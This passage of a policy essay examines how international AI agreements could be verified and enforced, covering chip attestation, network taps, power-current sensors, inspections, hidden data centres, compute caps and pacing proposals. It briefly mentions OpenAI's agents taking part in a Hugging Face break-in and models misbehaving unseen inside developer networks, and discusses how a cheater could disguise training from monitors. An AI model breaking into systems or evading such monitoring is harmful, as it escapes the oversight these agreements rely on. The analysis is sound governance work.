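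| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and similar signals | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and a secure place to rerun samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Violations of any kind | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Violations of any kind | Usable with little preparation |
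| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, computer networks | Violations of any kind, even without the other side's consent | Well established |

The first layer would give the clearest view, because each chip would sign a record of the code and data it ran. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried an early form of this in a pilot with Anthropic, running safety tests without exposing the model. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features on leading makers' chips, and most hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

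Taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers could add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But they measure a chip's activity only from the outside, which leaves a margin of error. Inspectors could reduce that margin by rerunning random segments of a declared training run on chips they trust and comparing the results.

The last three layers rely on secrets being hard to keep among many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But nobody knows how many of them would report their own government, and there will be fewer potential witnesses if AI systems take over more of the work.

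Layers can back each other up. Two that each catch half of all violations, and fail for unrelated reasons, together catch three-quarters. But as Baker and colleagues point out, a sensible cheater will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance each year of noticing a violation at a declared site but only a 20 percent chance of finding an undeclared one, the second figure is the one that matters. With a yearly chance of discovery *q*, the agreement holds if

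t/c ≤ (1 − d(1 − q))/(1 − d).

With *d* at 0.95, the limit is about 18 when *q* is 0.9 and only 4.8 when *q* is 0.2.

### Inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that most of the technology isn't ready and needs years of research. But Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement, because physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, a chip that could prove its own location would need security features that aren't yet reliable, but inspectors could visit a data centre now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

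Inspectors could also enforce a simple physical limit on the data flowing in and out of each group of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little traffic, but could not efficiently join a training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider a training cap difficult to verify, particularly as developers get better at training models across many sites.

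Baker and colleagues class cameras and inspections for hidden sites as supplements, because neither is reliable alone against a determined state. Their view is compatible with starting from inspections and adding better devices as they mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", but also labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An inspector who comes twice a year could miss a training run that starts and finishes between visits, so monthly visits or a permanent presence would be much more useful.

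Governments could practise verification before they sign an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States check on the chips it sells abroad with video inspections and guided remote tours of data centres. These methods only detect violations, and someone would still have to respond to what they find. But trying them would show what works, and it doesn't require a treaty with a rival.

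### Chips with built-in guarantees

A more ambitious proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is to put a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could report what the AI chip did or stop it from running forbidden work.

In *Part III* of a series on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rivals could trust one. The rivals could examine an existing open design together, or create a new one and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate on a design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave matching outputs. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5 percent of the AI chip's price to 10 percent.

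Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one. Older chips, which have no such processor, would need a registry.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rivals can prove an advanced chip free of sabotage. His design uses network taps built from ordinary components, so neither government has to trust a chip made by the other. He aims for a system that can be installed within weeks or months and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less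 than 1 percent. These are targets in a working draft, and the system has not been built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related device for the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would gather evidence of how the chips were used, and others would have to judge whether that use was allowed.

### A sensor that caught hidden training

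At least one of the six layers has made measurable progress. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. The monitoring software learned only from permitted work, which was idling and answering queries, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

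Two earlier studies instead used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Kimpson recounts that the software was right 97 or 98 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but in the worst case it missed more than half of the training when the operator disguised it in an unfamiliar way. Designers have less need to anticipate each disguise if the monitor flags anything unlike the declared work.

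A detection time of three seconds would nearly eliminate the delay in finding cheating at a monitored chip. But the experiment used a single chip and a tiny model, and the operator didn't adapt to the detector. The method also works only if the reference recording of permitted work is genuine and complete, so inspectors would have to be sure what the chip was doing while they recorded it.

False alarms could be a serious problem too. The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but at that rate 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Combining signals from many chips might greatly reduce that number, but Kimpson did not test this.

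Cankaya notes that a technical mismatch alone doesn't show whether cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error caused it. The checks deter nobody if a government can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement soon collapses if its rival treats every malfunction as a breach. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by establishing the cause.

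### Data centres that nobody declared

Sensors and inspectors are useful only at sites they can reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail. New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

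Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It also located the facilities that house 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This figure comes from a single analysis and assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. Smaller data centres look much like other commercial buildings.

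A lower compute cap is therefore harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a set amount of compute, with caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To reach 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, and a site of that size would be very hard to conceal. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time would take only about 290 chips. Each time governments lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms, violations will become harder to find.

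### Which promises can anyone check?

The table applies these methods to the promises that governments and companies have made or discussed.

| Promise | Outsiders can check now | Inspectors could check | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Whether a government has published such a policy | Logs of particular systems, if a military ever opened them | Whether officers really exercise judgement in secret operations |
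| Test models before release | Whether the developer published a report | Whether it tested the same model that it released | Whether the tests would reveal every serious danger |
| Report serious incidents | Whether a warning came before an incident became public | Company records, once something looks suspicious | How to be sure that nobody is concealing an incident |
| Stay below a compute cap | The location of most very large data centres | The number of chips at a declared site and, less reliably, their use | How to rule out small hidden sites |

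A promise about human control is the hardest to verify. Most of the six layers track large amounts of computing, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task. Counting chips would therefore reveal little. The useful evidence is inside command systems that no military would willingly show a rival, so verification would have to rely on whistleblowers and spies.

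*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states assure compliance by building AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a designated treaty. Such agents could help a government that wants to control its own forces, but a rival would still need to verify that the military was using those agents and not others.

A promise to test models is easier to verify. Anyone can see whether a company published a report. In principle, Confidential Computing could also show that the tested model is the one in use. This chip feature lets two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Outsiders can also test a public product directly, though this reveals nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

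An incident is easiest to check when it has a victim outside the company, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. The victim may go public, and the other government can then check whether it was warned about the incident. If a model misbehaves without leaving the developer's network, the other government may never learn of it unless an employee speaks up.

A compute cap is the promise that would benefit most from inspectors and the closest to getting better verification technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, estimates that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Limits on research would be harder to check because experiments leave fewer traces than a huge training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check them.

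### When inspection reveals too much

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. As Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert.

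Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state needs enough access to see whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if some level of access lets one state check compliance without putting the other's security at too much risk.

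Suppose that inspections reveal any cheating within a year but expose secrets that cost each government *h* a year. A compliant government then receives *c* − *h* each year, and a cheater receives *t* − *h* once. The agreement holds if

t ≤ (c − dh)/(1 − d).

If the harm from exposure is half the value of cooperation, the limit is 10.5 times *c*, still nearly twice the 5.4 that the agreement could withstand with no inspections and a four-year delay. If the harm is nine-tenths of that value, the limit falls to 2.9, and both governments would be better off without inspectors.

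In data centres, permitted and forbidden work may run on the same machines. To check a training cap, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley argues that a rival could use the answers to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites serve its military or intelligence agencies.

Disclosing the locations of the biggest data centres probably adds little risk, because large sites are hard to conceal anyway. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Still, a data centre's location can be sensitive. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March. Iranian state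 media said that one of them, in Bahrain, was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work.

Model weights are a harder case than missiles, because an inspector who can copy the weights has the model, while counting missiles doesn't give an inspector a missile. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides guard a separate group of chips. The developer would load its model onto them, and only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would come out. A pass-or-fail answer takes a single bit, whereas Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Cankaya would give inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but if the developer later altered the record, the record would no longer match its fingerprint.

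These methods protect the weights better than other information. Daley warns that a long series of harmless-looking answers could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. Better analysis helps inspectors but also makes each disclosure riskier, so the inspected state may offer less access. Opponents in the inspecting state can then cite the remaining doubt as proof that the other side is cheating, or could be, and demand more intrusive checks. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes that experts from both countries test what each method detects and leaks before negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the later treaty on nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

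### Does a thin agreement need checking?

If no party gains by breaking an agreement, it seems pointless to spend money and reveal secrets to verify it. The condition for late discovery supports this view. However long the lag, 1/(1 − dᴸ) is greater than 1, so if *t* is no larger than *c*, the agreement holds even if nobody ever discovers a breach. For example, a government that doesn't want software to launch its nuclear weapons will keep an agreement against it without inspections.

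A state has to believe that its rival is complying, and some Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons. A thin agreement meant mainly to reassure can fail even when both sides keep it, because neither can show the other that it is doing so. In that case, it may be worth sharing some evidence that is easy to provide, such as a published policy or regular visits between experts.

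The argument also holds only while neither side is strongly tempted to cheat. A promise to keep humans involved in targeting may suit both armies today, but one of them could be tempted to break it if it learns to fight much faster without human approval. That army would then have a strong reason to refuse new inspections.

Negotiators can estimate roughly when a compute cap will create a temptation to cheat. For example, a cap at ten times the largest training run would need no checking for about 17 months at the recent growth rate. But a flexHEG device could take almost two years to design and test, not counting installation, and the Oxford estimate for verifying data centres is a few years. If governments waited until the cap was binding, they would have to rely on inspectors and spies just as cheating became attractive. They would therefore have to start building the checks at or before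 the signing, when the cap does not yet restrict anyone.

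## What would binding limits ask for, and what stands in their way?

A cap on training compute at ten times the largest run would take more than a year to restrict anyone. The most demanding proposal would stop every leading AI company's training on the day it took effect. Several others are milder than that but stricter than the agreements governments have signed.

### A halt before superintelligence

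The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted by researchers at MIRI, a non-profit that wants a halt to more advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

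The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 500 times that much compute, and even DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that much. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques from an approved list.

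Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so anyone trying to cheat would need a much bigger cluster. Governments would have to locate the chips already in use as well as new ones.

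Better training methods would also undermine the chip limit. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years those 16 chips could do the equivalent of a present-day 10^24 FLOP training run in about seven months. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances general AI or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would have governments enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is more practical than it sounds if, as they estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

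The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change a FLOP threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. This would be faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol but weaker, because no majority could overrule a government that objected. Washington and Beijing would probably not join without that veto.

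Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, wording broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits would count as an attempt at superintelligence, so members would not have to prove what the offender was building.

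### Audits that could stop a project

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would let companies keep building larger models. For models above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes like Britain's would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

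A company would face paperwork and some delay if its models passed the audit, but it would have to stop if they failed. How much the treaty would require in practice therefore depends on the auditors, who would have to judge models with poor evaluation tools. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

Which institute decides would also matter. One that judged its own country's companies would be under pressure to let them go ahead. If foreign institutes could order a pause, Beijing might have to let American or British officials stop a Chinese company's project. Even the INF Treaty gave foreign officers no such power, allowing them only to watch and count.

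Other drafts are stricter. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes limits starting at 10^21 FLOP, which governments would meet at least once a year to review. A third draft in Scholefield and colleagues' review would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of what Grok 4 used.

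### Red lines that nobody has drawn

During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, a group that included former heads of state and Nobel laureates asked governments to agree on limits that no AI developer may cross. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) calls for limits that are verifiable, backed by "robust enforcement mechanisms" and in operation by the end of 2026.

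But the call doesn't name specific red lines, as the encyclopedia article *Global call for AI red lines* notes. This made it easier for people who disagree about the dangers to sign, but it also means governments could satisfy much of the call with a thin agreement. A ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons would mostly repeat the Lima statement, while a ban on AI systems that build their own successors would force the leading companies to change their plans. With less than a month to go, governments have not agreed to make either ban an enforceable rule.

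### Slowing down without stopping

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

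Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools in the employees' open letter are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not require anyone to slow down. OpenAI's endorsement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to start sooner. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

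1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

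Anthropic committed only to the first step, which requires it to let people in but does not require it to train anything more slowly. For the third step, Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A "speed limit" on self-improving AI might come later.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not address Amodei's main worry, which is what models do inside companies before release. Even the first step has been scaled back in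 practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for a law and set out five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release under the proposal. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps but proposes no values. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. The wait would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could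 extend it.

The speed limit would become more restrictive as AI research accelerated. If a company produces a new generation of models every six months, a 90-day wait would stretch this to nine months at most, cutting the pace by a third. If AI systems did most of the work and a generation took only one month, the same wait would stretch it to four, cutting the pace by three-quarters. A compute cap also becomes more restrictive over time, but this happens whether or not AI is doing the research.

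Anthropic now observes its own 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them. Some lawmakers consider even his proposed law too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

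### Would the United States lose its lead?

When a reporter asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He has since sounded more open to rules, though not consistently. In early November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, he told CBS that he had nothing against guardrails and would work with the Democrats on them, but he named no measure, according to a Reuters report on the Bulgarian site Vesti. Ten days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The next day he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi.

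His remarks are easiest to reconcile if he would accept rules that don't let China get ahead. He told CBS that he did not want regulation to leave the United States a distant second to China, which he said had no such limits. China does have rules for chatbots, but they don't cap how powerful a model can be.

The fear of losing the lead is reasonable if only one side slows down. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies delayed each generation of models by 90 days, lost the full 90 days each time, and China did not slow at all, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four. Scher and colleagues estimate that a complete American halt would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, replies that slowing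 American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. The lead would then last longer, but nobody knows by how much.

The fear is much weaker as an argument against a mutual limit, because the rival has to stop too. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American technological lead, and a government that expects to win the race won't give that up without getting a lot in return. If it also expects its rival to cheat, it may see little difference between a mutual limit and a unilateral one, so the case for a mutual limit depends heavily on verification.

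### A bargain between unequal rivals

The United States and its allies have far more computing power than China. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep this lead to shape the rules for AI, though it also has a commercial interest in this position because it has Chinese competitors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, would tighten controls on chips and protections against model theft. He thinks widening the lead over three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

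Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper doesn't speak for Xi, whose published remarks call for the two countries to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. A government could do both without making any company train a smaller model. Any Chinese leader would find it hard to accept a freeze that left America ahead, particularly while Washington is moving to restrict Chinese access to American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

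Kissinger's late attempt to limit multiple-warhead missiles shows the risk of waiting to negotiate from a stronger position. An American lead in chips may last longer than the lead in those missiles did, since China can't easily copy the machines that make chips. But Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. If he is right, waiting three to five years for a better bargaining position would be too long.

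The blog Continuations argues that China and the United States would both benefit from slowing down now. China could build up demand at home, and the United States could fix its energy supply. Both are real problems, but neither government has suggested that solving them is worth giving up an AI race. An agreement would more likely come from a shared belief that the race is dangerous.

### How large is the risk?

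Trump does not seem to share that belief. In September he attributed the warnings to "negative forces" and said their predictions would not come true. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies' requests for regulation reminded him of a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

Vance has some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Amodei's law would cover only frontier companies, which spares small ones until they try to compete with them. But we can't judge from Amodei's motives whether the danger is real. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of what Anthropic stands to gain, and many people who warn about AI have no company to protect.

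The evidence for an extreme danger is much thinner than the evidence for break-ins. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most put it lower. These estimates also concern something that has never happened, so experts can't check them against a record as they can with plane crashes.

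Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. That argument is persuasive if the halt would remove most of the risk. But an agreement that reduced the chance from 10 percent to 9 would be worth much less than one that reduced it to 1, and could create new dangers. Governments that disagree about the size of the risk may also disagree about how much a treaty would lower it.

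### What a delay would cost

If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, even a short delay would lead to more deaths, and a halt of several decades could lead to a great many more. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* also lists robotic labour among the benefits at stake.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could go on using existing models and have barely begun to find out what those models can do. This makes a delay less harmful, especially a short one. Existing models wouldn't help a patient whose cure depends on a model that nobody is allowed to build, though. The MIRI draft would allow specialised medical models, but only within its training limits.

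Investors would lose money as well. On 5 November, as some investors worried that a Democratic Congress would tighten regulation, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025. Continuations concedes that a slowdown would probably trigger a market correction, but argues that one now would be better than a larger crash later. Politicians who face elections every two years may not accept that trade-off.

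### Companies and countries that stay outside

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to win over its customers and researchers. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A national law could solve this problem within one country by binding every company there at once.

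A treaty needs a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left it. The world has so far survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one misaligned superintelligence, so they need a treaty that never fails.

They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before another country caught up. The two governments would have considerable power to bring others in, because few companies make advanced chips. Taiwan, where most of these chips are made, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. The two governments therefore have little reason to wait for other countries before they begin, but there is more reason to doubt that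 a halt could last for decades, since better methods would reduce the number of chips that a country outside the agreement needs.

### The case against binding limits

An opponent of binding limits can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still think a treaty would make matters worse, because governments would be setting its terms while they understood the technology poorly. Lawfare warns that the definitions in proposed laws may not fit future models. A bad treaty would also be harder to undo than a bad law, which a legislature can repeal. A government would need its rival's consent to change the treaty, or would have to leave and risk restarting the race.

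A halt might also prevent people from learning what they need to know to end it. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Under the MIRI draft, governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years. But if today's models differ as much from superintelligence as the 2023 models do from today's, researchers might never learn enough from them to meet that condition.

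Binding limits would also give governments powers they might abuse. Officials would watch large data centres, question scientists and decide which research to allow. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to the regulators who could shut it down. If members enforced the treaty by attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, they could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

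Scher and colleagues answer that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. They also argue that limits will be harder to enforce later, because there will be more chips to find and because, once a developer has trained a model that is dangerous to use, governments will have to police its use as well as new training. Researchers would still have plenty to study for some years during a halt, since Amodei himself calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

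The objections are strongest against a halt with no end date, which would do the most harm if its supporters were wrong about the danger. They are much weaker against a 90-day wait under a law that Congress could repeal, but that wait would accomplish little if Scher and colleagues are right. Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare now for a possible slowdown by taking steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

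## Does a thin agreement lead to binding limits or replace them?

Even the mildest binding limits require action by Congress or by two rival governments. Until that happens, the practical choice is usually between a thin agreement and no agreement. Some people expect a thin agreement to make binding limits easier to reach later, while others expect governments to sign it and then not pursue binding limits.

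### The case for starting thin

Supporters of thin agreements argue first that governments can reach them now. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British research programme K4DD, notes that governments can adopt non-binding agreements faster than binding ones and adapt them more easily, and that more governments will join because there is no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The United States and China may have no alternative. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

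A published promise also makes backsliding more visible. But no pledge stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, or Trump from revoking Biden's reporting rule. Supporters of pledges can point to Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this was consistent with the Seoul pledge to withhold dangerous models. But the decision was Anthropic's alone, and CSIS stresses that no authority could have compelled it. We don't know whether the company would have acted differently without the pledge.

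Thin agreements can spread the leaders' practices to other companies. The Seoul deadline probably did this when four companies published safety frameworks within about two weeks. But the frameworks are not very good. CSIS cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 34 percent for risk management. Supporters can answer that outsiders couldn't rate the frameworks at all if companies didn't have them.

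Regular talks help officials get to know one another. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite regular US-China talks on safety at sea as evidence that the two governments can keep a narrow dialogue going. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

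However, crisis hotlines between the United States and China have a discouraging record. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military planes collided near Hainan in 2001. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models and follow up, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". These criticisms are reasons to design a channel better, but they don't show that having one does harm.

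A thin agreement gives later negotiators and legislators a text to build on. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes how forums that set informal norms can help start negotiations on stricter rules, and can supply standards when those negotiations stall. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), claims that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime, and that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow first steps.

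In these cases, a narrow first step led to more. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no inspectors after more than fifty years, and nobody knows how many modest agreements were never followed by stronger ones. The other benefits, such as better contacts and wider use of safety frameworks, are worth having even without a law, but they aren't evidence that a law will follow.

### The case against

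Critics worry that a thin agreement gives current practice official approval. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that signed can now say the president endorsed its way of working. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, complain that the industry still largely regulates itself and that the Accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems. But once a company has publicly accepted a standard, journalists and regulators can ask whether the company meets it.

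A pledge can also reduce pressure to pass a law. Trump has presented the two as alternatives. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that his administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what he called "tremendous self-policing".

How much harm this does depends on how likely a law was to begin with. Suppose a thin agreement is worth *v* and a binding limit is worth *B*, and signing the thin agreement lowers the chance of the binding limit from *p* to *q*. Signing is worthwhile if

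v > (p − q)B.

Let *v* be 3 and *B* be 100. If a law had a 4 percent chance of passing and the pledge halved it, the loss would be 2, which is less than *v*, so signing would still be worthwhile. If the law had a 40 percent chance, the loss would be 20, and signing would do far more harm than good. The numbers are invented, but they show that the objection to signing is strongest when a law is likely. People who agree that pledges relieve pressure can therefore still disagree about signing one if they disagree about a law's chances.

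The third worry is that weak definitions become permanent. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect" among American states. After California settled on a mild law, legislators in New York and Massachusetts rewrote stricter bills to resemble it. Illinois is a counterexample because it has approved a bill that requires outside evaluations, which California's law does not require.

### From the Seoul pledge to law

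The best test so far is the path from the Seoul commitments of May 2024 to three later texts: the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Code sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in December 2025. The table is based mainly on the comparison by CSIS.

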